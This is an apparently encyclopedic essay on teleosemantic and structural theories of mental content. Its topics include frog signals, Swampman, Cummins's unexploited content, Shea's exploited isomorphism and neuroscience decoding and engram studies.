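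The tongue mechanism's function is presumably to get food. When the signal set it off in the past, the frog ate only if there was food within reach, so the signal means roughly that there is food here now. The food didn't have to be a fly, because other insects are nourishing too. Dark specks that weren't food did the frog no good, and neither did light or retinal patterns by themselves. On this theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it as food.

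A successful meal also required oxygen and gravity, but these don't become part of the content, because they are there whether or not the signal occurs. Karen Neander raised a harder case, in which the frog might die from eating an infected fly or be eaten by a nearby crow. So perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system would then need the function of producing signals that match this specific condition, and nothing that reaches the eye carries the necessary information. But if most flies are healthy, a moving speck is nearly as good a sign of healthy food as of food. The reply also makes the content depend partly on the producer, so Millikan can't derive the content from the consumer alone.

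David Papineau first defines a desire's content as the effect for which evolution or learning selected that type of desire. He then defines a belief's truth condition as, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief and a desire will satisfy that desire. When Mia goes to the fridge because she wants food, the belief she is acting on is true if there is food in the fridge.

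But Mia also needs to be right about where the fridge is. Papineau therefore applies the formula to sets of beliefs, and works out what each belief contributes by comparing different sets. Even a complete set of true beliefs doesn't guarantee success, because success also depends on things Mia may have no beliefs about, such as the oxygen in the room. The formula needs another condition, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

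Frogs may not have beliefs and desires, and Papineau used to doubt that such simple animals' states had definite contents. He later extended the theory to them by taking a signal's content to be the condition that ensures the consumer's behaviour fulfils its function. *Teleosemantics* (2016) analyses monkeys' alarm calls in the same way. The hearers' response determines a call's truth condition, so a call that makes them take cover is about the sort of danger that makes taking cover worthwhile.

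### What the eye detects

Fred Dretske began with a relation called indication. In its strict form, a state R indicates F if F is present and, given suitable background conditions,

P(F | R) = 1.

Indication can't be mistaken, but a state can have the *function* of indicating F and fail to indicate it. In Dretske's later work, states acquire this function through learning. Suppose a young bird has an inner state that occurs when there are flies about. Pecking when in that state brings food, so the state comes to control pecking through learning. The state then represents flies, because it gained this control by indicating them. On Dretske's theory, then, a state must affect behaviour and must have acquired that effect because of what it indicated.

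Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) presents a dilemma for this account. If indication is strict, the state must coincide perfectly with flies throughout the learning period. But animals make mistakes while learning, and they often keep learning all their lives. If indication can be looser, the state indicates many things at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the state occurs there is a fly 90% of the time, prey of some kind 95%, and a small dark speck 99%. All three correlate with the reward to some degree, so it is unclear which of them explains why the state got its job.

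Dretske worried about some marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The bacteria need to be where there is little oxygen to survive, and the magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. The magnets have then misrepresented where there is little oxygen if their function is to indicate that, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

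In 1986 Dretske proposed that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing have states with definite contents. If a bird can learn to find flies by sound as well as by sight, and perhaps later by smell, its state can't represent just a fixed list of sights and sounds. Critics dispute whether this ability is enough to make content definite. The proposal also excludes inborn responses, so the frog's signal would have no definite content if evolution rather than learning connected it to the tongue.

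Neander's theory applies to inborn perception. In slightly simplified form, a perceptual state R represents C if

1. natural selection favoured the sensory system for producing R in response to C, and
2. if it also favoured the system for responding to something nearer, such as light reflected from C, this was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

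The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It doesn't respond to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured it for doing so. Neander concludes that the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't misperceived anything. But frogs with a damaged thalamus, a relay station in the brain, do misperceive things, since they lunge at an experimenter's hand or their own legs.

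Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to show what is wrong with looking only at a state's benefits to decide its content. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf in that direction. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will willingly approach it.

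On Neander's theory, the state means red, which is more plausible. Millikan accepts the odd consequence about the kimu, arguing that we must distinguish what a state represents from the properties that cause it. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food, because nutritional value is invisible. That is a good point about thoughts of food, but it doesn't show that an animal's states early in visual processing are about nutrition. Vision scientists usually suppose that the brain represents the surface features of objects first and works out their importance later.

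Even on Neander's theory, the frog's signal has content partly because of downstream use, although that use doesn't determine which content it has. Garson and Papineau point out in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that Neander agrees selection favours responses to small dark things because responding this way helps the animal eat. If nothing had ever acted on the frog's signal, these responses would have brought no benefit, and the visual system would not have acquired the function of producing them.

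### Fodor's theory without a consumer

Jerry Fodor wanted to explain error without relying on biological functions. Suppose that on a dark night Tom takes a cow for a horse, and the cow causes an inner state H. According to Fodor, H means horse if

1. horses cause H, and
2. anything else that causes H does so only because horses do, while horses would cause H even if the other things didn't.

If horses had no connection with H, Tom wouldn't go into H when he mistook a cow for a horse. But if he learned to tell cows from horses perfectly, horses would still cause H. Cows' causing H depends on horses' causing it, and not the reverse, so Tom is in error when a cow causes H. These conditions don't require a consumer, so H would mean horse even if Tom never did anything as a result of being in H, provided the right causal connections held.

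The theory has more trouble with frogs. Flies and pellets both cause the signal by being small, dark and moving, and neither connection depends on the other. Fodor accepts that the frog isn't making a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Buckner quotes him as saying that frogs have "no way at all of telling flies from bee-bees" and will go on snapping at pellets forever. People make mistakes, but they can usually discover and correct them.

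Daniel Dennett objects that the original problem returns. Something must establish that H means horse and not "horse or other animal that looks like one". Horses cause H by looking like horses. If looking like a horse stopped causing H, neither horses nor cows would cause it at a distance, so both connections seem to depend on the appearance. Fodor could insist that we imagine breaking the connection with horses in some other way, but then he needs to explain which way, and why, without assuming that H is about horses.

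### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett's view relies on the example of an American drinks machine. A US quarter puts the machine into an internal state, Q, and it accepts the coin. Some metal slugs also cause Q, which the owners regard as an error. Someone then moves the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and composition as US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine therefore accepts them without adjustment. Quarter-balboas are now the right coins, and accepting a US quarter is an error.

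According to Dennett, what the machine's state means when it accepts its first quarter-balboa depends on how the machine got to Panama. If a local drinks company chose it for its ability to accept quarter-balboas, the state means "quarter-balboa" from the start. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones can come to mean "quarter-balboa" once somebody notices that the machine is useful and starts using it.

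Dennett uses the example in an argument about minds, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Q means "US quarter" in the United States and "quarter-balboa" in Panama.
2. Nothing inside the machine has changed.
3. So what Q means depends on the job the machine has been given.
4. Human minds also got their jobs from outside, through natural selection.
5. So what people's inner states mean also depends on those jobs, and if it is unclear what the job is, no deeper fact settles what the state means.

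The usual reply is that Q has no content of its own. Its content comes from the purposes of the machine's owners, who care about quarters or quarter-balboas. John Searle, Fodor and Dretske all distinguish this derived content from the content of human thoughts. If they are right, premise 1 is just a convenient way of talking about machines, and we can't conclude anything about minds from it.

Dennett answers with another story, in which you want to survive until the twenty-fifth century and have yourself frozen inside a robot that will protect you. You will be unconscious, so the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, perhaps in competition with other robots. He argues that if the robot's states have only borrowed content because you built it for your own purposes, human states must also have borrowed content, because humans evolved as machines for preserving genes.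 Dretske replies that the robot could acquire content of its own by learning, though it wouldn't have any when it was first switched on.

The comparison with genes is weaker than Dennett suggests. A drinks machine's states can get their contents from its owner's thoughts about coins, but genes have no thoughts from which human minds could get theirs. Natural selection has no contents either, so if it gives inner states their contents, that sounds more like an explanation of original content than a denial of it. Dennett is willing to call natural selection the original source, but denies that it always gives a state a definite content. Step 5 also needs the claim that there is sometimes no fact about what a trait was selected for. Millikan and Neander would both say that there is such a fact about the frog, though they disagree about what it is.

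In both countries, Q's consumer inside the machine responds to it in the same way, by releasing a drink. If Q's meaning changes, it is because the machine has a different purpose, which comes from the machine's history or from the people around it, and not because another part of the machine has begun to treat Q differently.

### Use now, use in the past and readiness for use

There are at least three ways in which a state's content might depend on downstream use:

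- **Use now.** This occurrence of the state has content only if something acts on it.
- **Past use of the type.** This occurrence has content only if something acted on earlier states of the same type, or on earlier products of the same mechanism.
- **Readiness for use.** This occurrence has content only if some part of the system is able to act on it, whether or not it does.

None of the theories described so far requires a state to be used every time it occurs. Suppose a fly passes a frog that is too full to eat. The signal occurs, but the frog doesn't strike. On Millikan's theory the signal still means food, because its meaning comes from how earlier signals helped earlier frogs. If content required some consumer to act on each occurrence, a state would lose its content whenever the animal was tired, distracted or asleep.

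Past use and readiness for use usually go together, but a signal can have one without the other. If a surgeon cuts the connection between a frog's visual system and its tongue, the signal has a history of use but is no longer ready for use. Garson and Papineau explain that a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present structure. The signal should therefore keep its content after the operation. An accidental duplicate of a healthy frog would have a signal that is ready to trigger the tongue but has no history of use.

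| Theory | Connection cut after a history of use | Accidental duplicate with no history |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Has content | No content |
| Papineau | Has content | No content |
| Dretske, for learned responses | Has content | No content until it learns |
| Neander | Has content | No content |
| Fodor | Has content | Has content |

Fodor's answers assume that the causal connections between the world and the state are intact. The other theories in the table all require past use, directly or through the selection of the producer, and none treats present readiness as sufficient. Robert Cummins also objects to requiring past use, arguing that a state can have content the system has never exploited.

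### Swampman and theories based on history

Swampman is the human version of the duplicate frog. He is a copy of Davidson, so he would greet Davidson's friends and find his way to Davidson's house. Yet on most teleosemantic theories he begins without any beliefs, because nothing in his head has a function.

Dretske tries to make this easier to accept by imagining a whirlwind that accidentally assembles a duplicate of his Toyota Tercel. The needle on the duplicate's fuel gauge might go up and down with the level in the tank. But nobody designed it to do this, and Dretske expects us to agree that it doesn't represent the amount of fuel. If the needle stuck, it would inconvenience a driver, but the gauge wouldn't be failing to do its job.

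*Teleosemantics and Swampman* adds that we can explain much of what Swampman does without crediting him with real content. A hiker could use a rock that happens to be shaped like Davidson's house to work out where the back door is, and the rock would be accurate by luck. Similarly, Swampman's brain happens to match Davidson's surroundings, which explains why he gets home. For practical purposes, we can treat his states as if they were about the house.

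The paper argues that this practical content doesn't allow for false thoughts. When Davidson mistakes an elm for a beech, his past dealings with beeches make his state a false belief that the tree is a beech. If Swampman has a state that fits elms and beeches equally well, nothing in his past makes it about one rather than the other. If he had appeared on a rather different planet, there would be no reason to say he had false beliefs about that planet instead of accurate ones about somewhere else.

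This is convincing about elms and beeches, but less so about simpler mistakes. Suppose Swampman reaches for a glass that turns out to be a reflection. His hand closes on air, he looks surprised, and he turns round to find the real glass. It is hard to believe he made no mistake, even in his first minute of existence.

Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman carry little weight because teleosemantics is a theory about what content really is. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that wasn't H2O, even though such water is impossible. Papineau grants that Swampman might have beliefs, but replies that teleosemantics describes what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that if beliefs could exist without any history of selection, it is hard to see how having a belief could consist in having a state with such a history.

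The theory faces a further difficulty if Swampman is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that sounds like a state with content. Dretske denied that a person's present physical state is enough for such sensations. Neander and Papineau instead deny that conscious states must be about anything. Both answers are possible, but each makes the theory depend on a controversial claim about consciousness.

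Bence Nanay avoids the problem by defining function without appealing to history. On his view, a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's perceptions would help him avoid traffic, so the states that guide his actions can have content immediately. But Garson and Papineau think such theories have trouble explaining malfunction. A badly damaged eye can't contribute to fitness by seeing, and without appealing to the eye's history, it is less clear why seeing is still its function.

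### States too new to have a past

New states are a more practical problem than Swampman, because everyone has them. People can think about microwave ovens, which played no part in human evolution, and can have thoughts that nobody has had before.

Garson and Papineau explain some new contents through competition between synapses, the connections between neurons. They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. Synapse S1 is active when the rat sees something red, S2 when it sees something blue, and both lead to a neuron that makes the rat feed. Only red things bring a reward, so the brain keeps S1 and eliminates S2. S1 now has the function of making the rat feed, because the brain kept it for doing that. Its activity represents something edible on Millikan's view, or something red on Neander's.

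Justine Kingsbury objects that this makes functions too easy to acquire. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, but hardness isn't their function. Garson and Papineau reply that the rocks, unlike the synapses, aren't in competition, since the survival of one rock makes no difference to how fast another erodes.

On this account, S1 gets its new function only after it has been useful. Other states can have a function before they do anything. Millikan's (1989) *In Defense of Proper Functions* describes "derived" functions, which an item gets from the functions of the mechanism that produced it. A chameleon might sit on a shade of yellow that none of its ancestors encountered. Its skin changes to match, and the new colour has the function of hiding the chameleon against that yellow, because the colour-changing mechanism has the function of hiding chameleons against whatever is behind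 them.

Garson and Papineau apply the idea to a dog that repeatedly hears a bell before it gets food. The neurons that respond to the bell become connected to those that respond to the food because they are active together, whether or not the connection benefits the dog. But evolution presumably favoured this kind of learning because it recorded regularities in animals' surroundings, so the new connection represents that food follows the bell. If the dog moves house the next day and never hears the bell again, the connection still had content, even though the dog never used it.

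Honeybee dances are closer to language. A returning bee dances, and the direction and length of part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. Millikan thinks each dance gets its content from the rule that connects the whole range of dances with locations. A dance for a location that no bee has visited before therefore has content, much as a new sentence does if its words and grammar are familiar. Papineau could say something similar about a new desire to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. No one has ever benefited from that desire, but its parts have appeared in many other desires.

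The past use that these theories require therefore need not involve the particular state, or even any earlier state with the same content, as long as the mechanism or system of signals that produced the state has the right history.

### Buckner on future correction

Buckner instead appeals to future learning. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so if only her past abilities counted, her inner state might mean "cat or tiger". Buckner thinks the state already meant "cat", because she would probably learn from such mistakes and the state would then respond more reliably to cats.

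The theory applies to creatures that constantly predict what they will perceive and adjust their inner states when the predictions fail. Suppose someone takes a plastic decoy for a duck. The person expects it to quack, and it doesn't, so next time quacking will count for more and shape for less. After many such corrections the state settles down and tracks something that makes for good predictions, such as ducks. Buckner's definition is roughly:

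Suppose a state R now responds to features F in an environment E. R represents whatever property it would most probably become better at indicating in E if properly functioning error correction changed it.

The learner can notice that there was no quacking without knowing that the state is about ducks, because it compares what it expected to perceive with what it perceived. So explaining content by the correction of errors need not be circular, even though an error seems to be a mismatch with the content. The explanation also doesn't require the future to affect the present. The content depends on how the learner is now disposed to change, and the learner has that disposition even if it never meets another decoy.

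Frogs keep snapping at pellets no matter how many they swallow, so their signals don't have this kind of content. Buckner allows that these signals may have a simpler kind that comes from natural selection. Ravens seem to be different. They guard their hidden food more carefully when another raven is watching, which could mean that they represent what the other bird sees, or only where its head is pointing. In a 2016 experiment by Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner, ravens first learned to look through a peephole and steal food that they had watched a person hide. Later they hid food while the peephole was open and a loudspeaker played the sounds of a raven next door. They couldn't see another bird, but they behaved as they did when one was watching through a window, not as they did when the window was covered.

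Buckner concludes that the ravens had been representing seeing all along, because they could connect it with a new cue unrelated to head direction. Some sceptics are unconvinced, but the experiment is at least evidence that the ravens could extend what they had learned in the way the theory requires.

Swampman can also be surprised and learn from his mistakes, but whether he passes Buckner's test as soon as he reaches for the reflected glass depends on what "properly functioning" means. He passes if it means that error correction works well. But if error correction must work as it evolved to, he fails, and the theory depends on evolutionary history after all.

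The definition also makes content depend on the learner's environment. If the girl moved to a place with many tigers and no cats, her next corrections might make the same inner state better at picking out tigers. Its content could therefore change as soon as she arrived, before she had learned anything, much as the coin machine's did in Panama. Buckner accepts that such a state might be coming to represent tigers, or might split into two, and regards this as a question for research. But it is odd that the content of a child's thoughts about her cat at home should change just because she has moved.

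## Content that a mind or brain has but does not use

The philosopher Robert Cummins thinks inner representations can have contents that the mind or brain containing them is not yet able to exploit. The same seems true of a street map. For years Mia uses hers only to see where to turn. Then a friend explains the scale, and she starts working out how far she will have to walk. The map hasn't changed, so it is natural to say that the distances were on it all along and that Mia has only now learned to read them.

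Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues (2006), in *Representation and unexploited content*, use this possibility to attack teleosemantics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory of content is good enough for cognitive science only if it allows a representation to have content that the system containing it is currently unable to exploit.
2. Teleosemantic theories derive content from what evolution or learning selected representations, or the mechanisms that make and read them, to do.
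3. Content that a system can't exploit does nothing for the system, so selection can't have favoured anything because of it.
4. So teleosemantic theories can't allow unexploited content.
5. So teleosemantic theories are not good enough for cognitive science.

Learning provides the best support for premise 1. If the distances had appeared on the map only when Mia learned to read them, we couldn't explain her success by saying she had discovered something already there. Similarly, when one part of a young animal's brain begins to use signals that another part has been sending for weeks, it is tempting to say that the animal has learned to use what those signals already represented.

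Premise 3 is too strong, because a system that can't exploit a content now may have exploited it before. On most teleosemantic theories, for example, a frog's signals keep their content after a surgeon cuts them off from the tongue. The argument therefore needs contents that neither the animal nor its ancestors have ever exploited.

### Content as shared structure

Cummins can allow unused content because he thinks a representation gets its content from its own form. On his view, it represents whatever shares its structure, as a map does. Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, explains that Cummins contrasts this view with "use" theories, a label Cummins applies even to Fodor's theory.

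Philosophers usually define shared structure by means of a function f that pairs each part of the representation with something in the world. Suppose V is a relation between the parts, and H is a relation between the things. The two structures correspond if, for all parts v₁ and v₂,

V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

For example, a function f could pair three dots in a row on a sheet of paper, from left to right, with Lisbon, Madrid and Rome. One dot is then left of another if and only if its city is west of the other dot's city. The positions of the outer dots match the fact that Lisbon is west of Rome, even if nobody has compared those two dots.

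Accuracy can then come in degrees. If the mapmaker puts Rome in the middle and Madrid on the right, the map is right about two pairs of cities and wrong about the third. David Yates (2012), reviewing Cummins's collected papers, *The World in the Head*, notes that Cummins wants this graded notion for map-like representations, which Cummins doesn't regard as simply true or false.

Cummins also describes a driverless car that cannot sense the road. As the car moves, its wheels turn cogs that draw a card past a steering pin. The pin follows a slit in the card, and the car turns right when the slit bends right. If the bends in the slit match the bends in the track, the car gets round without hitting the sides. Suppose somebody stops the car halfway. The second half of the slit has never steered the car, but it still matches the second half of the track, and this match explains why the car will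 reach the end if somebody restarts it.

Cummins explains error by distinguishing what a representation represents from its target, which is what the system needs it to represent. Suppose a chess program needs a model of the current position but produces a model of a different one. According to Cummins, the model correctly represents that other position, and the error lies in applying it to the current game.

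### Too many matches

Hilary Putnam opens *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant crawling across sand. By chance, its trail looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to depict anyone, and Putnam thinks it hasn't drawn a picture of him. If Putnam is right, resembling Churchill isn't enough to make a line represent him.

Shared structure is even easier to find than shared appearance. The three dots that match Lisbon, Madrid and Rome also match three sisters in order of age, if "to the left of" corresponds to "older than". And if there are no limits on which relations count, the dots match any three things related in any way at all. Pair the dots with the three things however you like, and define V by the rule

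V(v₁, v₂) holds exactly when H(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds.

The two structures now correspond by definition. The only real requirement is that there be enough dots.

Cummins accepts that representations are everywhere because matching structures are everywhere. According to Yates, Cummins thinks this is a problem only for people who confuse a representation's content with its target. The ant's trail represents Churchill, along with everything else that has the same structure, but it isn't *about* Churchill, because no system has applied it to him.

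The dispute over unused content is partly verbal. In *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, Millikan suggests reading "isomorph", something with the same structure as another thing, wherever Cummins writes "representation". Only the application of an isomorph to a target can be correct or mistaken, and Cummins thinks the target depends on a biological function or something similar. So if content is what makes a state accurate or inaccurate, Cummins's own theory makes content depend on what the state is for.

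Millikan also argues that a target isn't enough to determine whether a representation is correct. A model of a chess position could match any position, given a suitable rule for reading it, so we need to know which rule applies before we can say whether the model correctly represents the current game. The obvious candidate is the rule that the rest of the system follows, or is designed to follow, but that would turn Cummins's theory into a use theory. Cummins instead allows a representation to be correct even if it is upside down from its user's point of view. Millikan finds this odd, because the system could then fail when it acts on a correct representation.

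Maps drawn for different readers support Millikan's point. The London Underground map shows the order of the stations and where the lines meet, but distances on paper don't match distances on the ground. Passengers don't usually consider this an error. The map doesn't represent distance, because its makers didn't design it to be read that way. Mia's map does represent distance, because its makers drew it to scale for people who could use a ruler. Her failure to use the distances therefore doesn't show that they had content independently of every reader.

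### Shea's requirement that structure do some work

Nicholas Shea keeps the idea that shared structure can provide content but adds that the system must exploit it. In an earlier article, *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, he observes that a clear match often plays no part in how a system uses its representations. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives roughly these conditions for a relation V between internal states to represent a relation H in the world:

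1. V and H correspond, later processing is systematically sensitive to V, and H matters to the system's tasks.
2. This correspondence helps to explain, through the way the system processes V, how it performs those tasks.

The conditions exclude accidental matches. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the towns, rivers and mountains of India under some mapping. The British still surveyed India for decades because the survey gave them maps on which distance on paper, which they could easily see, matched a relation they cared about.

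Shea's main example of a match that does meet the conditions comes from the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. Place cells there each fire when the rat is at a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate each other, and the rat can use these links to pick a short route back to food from various starting points. The links therefore represent which places are close together. If later processing did not use these links, they would still match the layout of the maze but would not represent it.

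Honeybee dances differ from each other in a way that matches the differences between directions of flight. But a bee deciding where to go responds to one dance and doesn't compare it with others. So although each dance indicates where the nectar is, Shea denies that the relations between dances represent anything. Cummins would presumably say that these relations have content the bee doesn't exploit.

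Shea's theory also gives a reason to doubt premise 1. Later processing can become sensitive to a relation it used to ignore, and that relation may already have matched something useful in the world. This match is enough to explain why learning to exploit the relation helps. In Mia's case, measuring works because distances on paper were already proportional to distances on the ground. Calling this proportion "content" before anyone could read it adds nothing to the explanation.

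Shea's conditions for content don't require every part of a structure to have been used. Shea imagines adding to a rat's hippocampus a new place cell that doesn't respond to any location. If the cell had the right links to the other cells, it would represent a location because of its position in the network, just as an unlabelled dot on a map represents a town because of its distance from other dots.

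But "exploiting structure" can be interpreted in more than one way. Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* (2026) describes a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when there is ultrasound, which may come from a hunting bat, and off when there isn't. If the cell fires 50 times faster when it is on, and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise, then "fires 50 times faster than" corresponds to "has 20,000 times the frequency of". This match between the cell's states and the sounds would help explain why the cricket escapes.

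The cricket, however, only reacts to whichever state the cell is in and never uses the relation between on and off. Someone planning a journey from Paris to Berlin, by contrast, relies on how the dots on the map are connected and how far apart they are. Artiga distinguishes using the states from using the relations between them. Shea's theory requires that the relations be used, so it does not count the cricket's cell as a structural representation, though the cell could still represent bats or ultrasound in some other way. Artiga doubts that even the stricter versions identify one distinctive kind of representation, because the extra conditions may be what provides the explanation.

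### A general rule for reading

Teleosemantics can allow more unexploited content than premise 3 suggests. Millikan, in *A Bet With Peacocke*, argues that a representation's truth condition doesn't depend on what would make that particular representation useful. Suppose a bee dance points to a spot with no nectar, but a strong east wind blows the bees west to a spot that has some. The dance was still wrong, because dances get their content from the rule that explains most of their past successes.

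This rule also applies to a dance that no bee watches, and the rule for the first half of the slit in Cummins's car extends to the half that the pin hasn't reached. These contents are unexploited, but each system already has a way of exploiting contents of that kind.

Christopher Peacocke objected that some beliefs are about things that can never affect the believer. For example, a belief about all stars is partly about stars so far away that nothing from them could ever reach us. Millikan replies that people developed the ability to think about "all" things of a kind in cases where every one of them mattered. Someone might have needed to know whether all the cookies were gone, or whether all the students had turned up for an exam. If these cases established a general rule, the belief about stars covers the distant ones too, even though no one could use that part of its content.

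A general rule faces the objection that past successes fit many rules. Manolo Martínez raised this kind of problem in 2013 for Millikan's account of new signs. Leahy (2016), in *Simplicity and elegance in Millikan's account of productivity*, describes the problem as related to Kripke's argument about addition and quaddition, but weaker and therefore harder to refute. Leahy answers it partly by explaining how simplicity and elegance help to select the rule. As with Lewis's straight grammars, something besides past use must favour the ordinary way of extending it.

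The general rule covers unread messages in a familiar code, but not a code that nothing has ever read. If the strength of some signal in a rat's brain happened to match the temperature, but no part of any rat's brain had ever responded to that strength, there would be no past successes from which to derive a rule. Cummins would say the signal represents temperature. Millikan and Shea would say it merely carries information about temperature, and could come to represent temperature if the rat learned to use it.

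### The encrypted file

Whether a content is usable depends on who is trying to use it. Baker and colleagues compare signals from the retina with an encrypted file. One could say that the file represents its original contents only for people who have the key and can apply it. Similarly, a person's own brain can tell from retinal signals which objects are in view, because its later stages amount to a very specialised decoder, while an outsider with a simple decoder can't.

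Suppose Tom wants to store the number 725. He adds the digits of a secret key, 491, to the digits of the number one at a time, dropping any tens:

7 + 4 → 1, 2 + 9 → 1, 5 + 1 → 6.

The file contains 116. Anyone with the key can subtract it and get 725 back. But subtracting a different key, 818, gives 308, and each three-digit string has a key that produces it. So the digits 116 alone don't determine that they stand for 725 rather than 308.

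If a burglar steals the file but not the key, it is natural to say that the file still contains Tom's number and that the burglar can't read it. The file still seems to contain the number even if Tom loses the key and nobody can ever read the file again. What Tom did when he made the file determines which number it encodes. Suppose instead that a cat walks across the keyboard and types 116. Some possible key would turn this into 725, but the cat's digits don't stand for 725, because no one has ever used that key, or any other, to encode them.

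So content can survive after every reader has lost access to it, but the fact that something could be read a certain way isn't enough to give it content. This fits teleosemantics better than it fits Cummins, who would have to say that the cat's file represents 725, 308 and everything else that some key would extract from it. Tom's file differs from a brain, though, because Tom's intentions helped to fix the code. In a brain, the way the parts developed to work together has to fix it.

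Engineers can also add a new reader. Baker and colleagues give the example of brain signals that track an intended movement but don't activate any muscles. A computer can decode these signals to move a robotic arm. Research on macaques suggests that the patterns best suited to this purpose are largely ones the brain already produces regularly, presumably because they already have effects elsewhere. So the brain may already have been using the content that the computer decodes.

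### What researchers can decode and what the brain uses

Interventions provide the clearest evidence that a brain uses a signal. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to report the overall direction of a cloud of moving dots with an eye movement. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random. On some trials the researchers passed a tiny current through an electrode in area MT, where neighbouring cells tend to respond most strongly to the same direction of motion. At many sites the current made the monkeys more likely to choose the direction that the stimulated cells responded to most strongly.

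Stimulating "upward" cells produced more "upward" answers, which fits the content those cells are supposed to have. If the current had only made the monkeys worse at the task, it would have shown that MT matters, but not that its cells stand for particular directions. Baker and colleagues mention similar evidence about the fusiform face area, where electrical stimulation makes people see something like a face, and damage impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities.

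Other signals are easy for researchers to decode but have no such connection with behaviour. In 2007 Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people as they tried to categorise objects under conditions difficult enough that they often made mistakes. They found information about the category in patterns of activity in the retinotopic cortex, which is laid out like a map of the visual field, and in the lateral occipital complex, which responds to the shapes of objects. But only the lateral occipital complex had a stronger category pattern when people answered correctly than when they made a mistake.

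Williams and colleagues concluded that the brain reads out some of these patterns in performing the task but not others. Later visual areas get much of their input from the retinotopic cortex, so the result concerns only the particular pattern that the scanner picked up there, which may be a by-product of the signals those areas use. The result is also only a correlation. People may have been paying more attention on the trials they got right, which could have strengthened a pattern that didn't cause the answer.

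A later study by Tijl Grootswagers, Radoslaw Cichy and Thomas Carlson found a similar gap. Heemskerk reports in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) that only part of the information they could decode was statistically related to people's eventual responses.

In 2019, Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein attacked what they called the decoder's dictum, the principle that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They objected that researchers train a decoder to sort brain scans by any differences that help, whether or not the rest of the brain responds to those differences. Successful decoding therefore shows that information is present, but it is a poor guide to what the brain represents. They added that finding a link with behaviour helps but is still "not enough to warrant inferences to representational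 content" (quoted by Heemskerk).

Heemskerk accepts the criticism and proposes limiting a state's content to what later parts of the brain can decode from it. Heemskerk argues that if nothing in the brain could register some piece of information, changing it would make no difference to what the animal does or how it does it, so the information can't help explain the animal's abilities.

The main example is a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for features such as skin texture, and recorded how individual brain cells responded. A cell's response depended on a weighted sum of the numbers,

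a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀,

where the x's describe the face and the a's describe what the cell is sensitive to. On average a cell was sensitive to about six dimensions. Using roughly 200 cells, Chang and Tsao could work backwards and reconstruct the face the monkey was looking at with remarkable accuracy.

The code is so simple that the monkey's brain could plausibly read it too. But Heemskerk acknowledges that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers can decode, and that the claim about the brain needs further tests. Heemskerk therefore proposes a better standard for attributing content but does not yet show that these cells meet it.

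Under this standard, a state also keeps its content if later areas could decode it but don't, so Heemskerk allows content that the brain doesn't use. The standard rules out the kind of content Cummins wants, which no part of the brain can use yet. Cummins could reply that such content explains what an animal can learn, even if it doesn't explain what the animal does now. Shea's answer applies here too, since unread information is enough to explain why there was something useful to learn.

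### Silent engrams

An engram is the lasting change in the brain that stores a memory. In 2012 a group led by Susumu Tonegawa at MIT reactivated one in mice. They genetically engineered the mice so that cells in part of the hippocampus became sensitive to light if they were active while the mouse learned to fear a chamber where it got shocks. Later, shining light into the mouse's brain made it freeze in fear in a different chamber, where it had never been shocked. Light didn't make mice freeze when the light-sensitive cells were ones that had been active in a harmless place, even though these mice had also learned to fear another place.

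In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues used the method to study amnesia. After the shocks, they gave some mice anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making the proteins needed to consolidate a memory. Back in the chamber the next day, these mice froze much less than untreated mice, as though they had forgotten the shocks. Yet when the researchers shone light on the labelled cells, the treated mice froze about as much as the others. The drug had prevented the labelled cells from strengthening their connections in the usual way, but the cells were still connected to each other in a distinctive pattern.

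Dheeraj Roy, Tonegawa and colleagues named these memories silent engrams in 2017. Light could still trigger recall eight days after the learning, and weak light triggered only partial recall. Light no longer triggered recall when they blocked the labelled cells' connections to the cells they normally activate, but it still did when they blocked the connections from earlier cells. They also made the engrams respond to natural cues again by boosting a protein that helps the cells regrow the small spines on which they receive signals.

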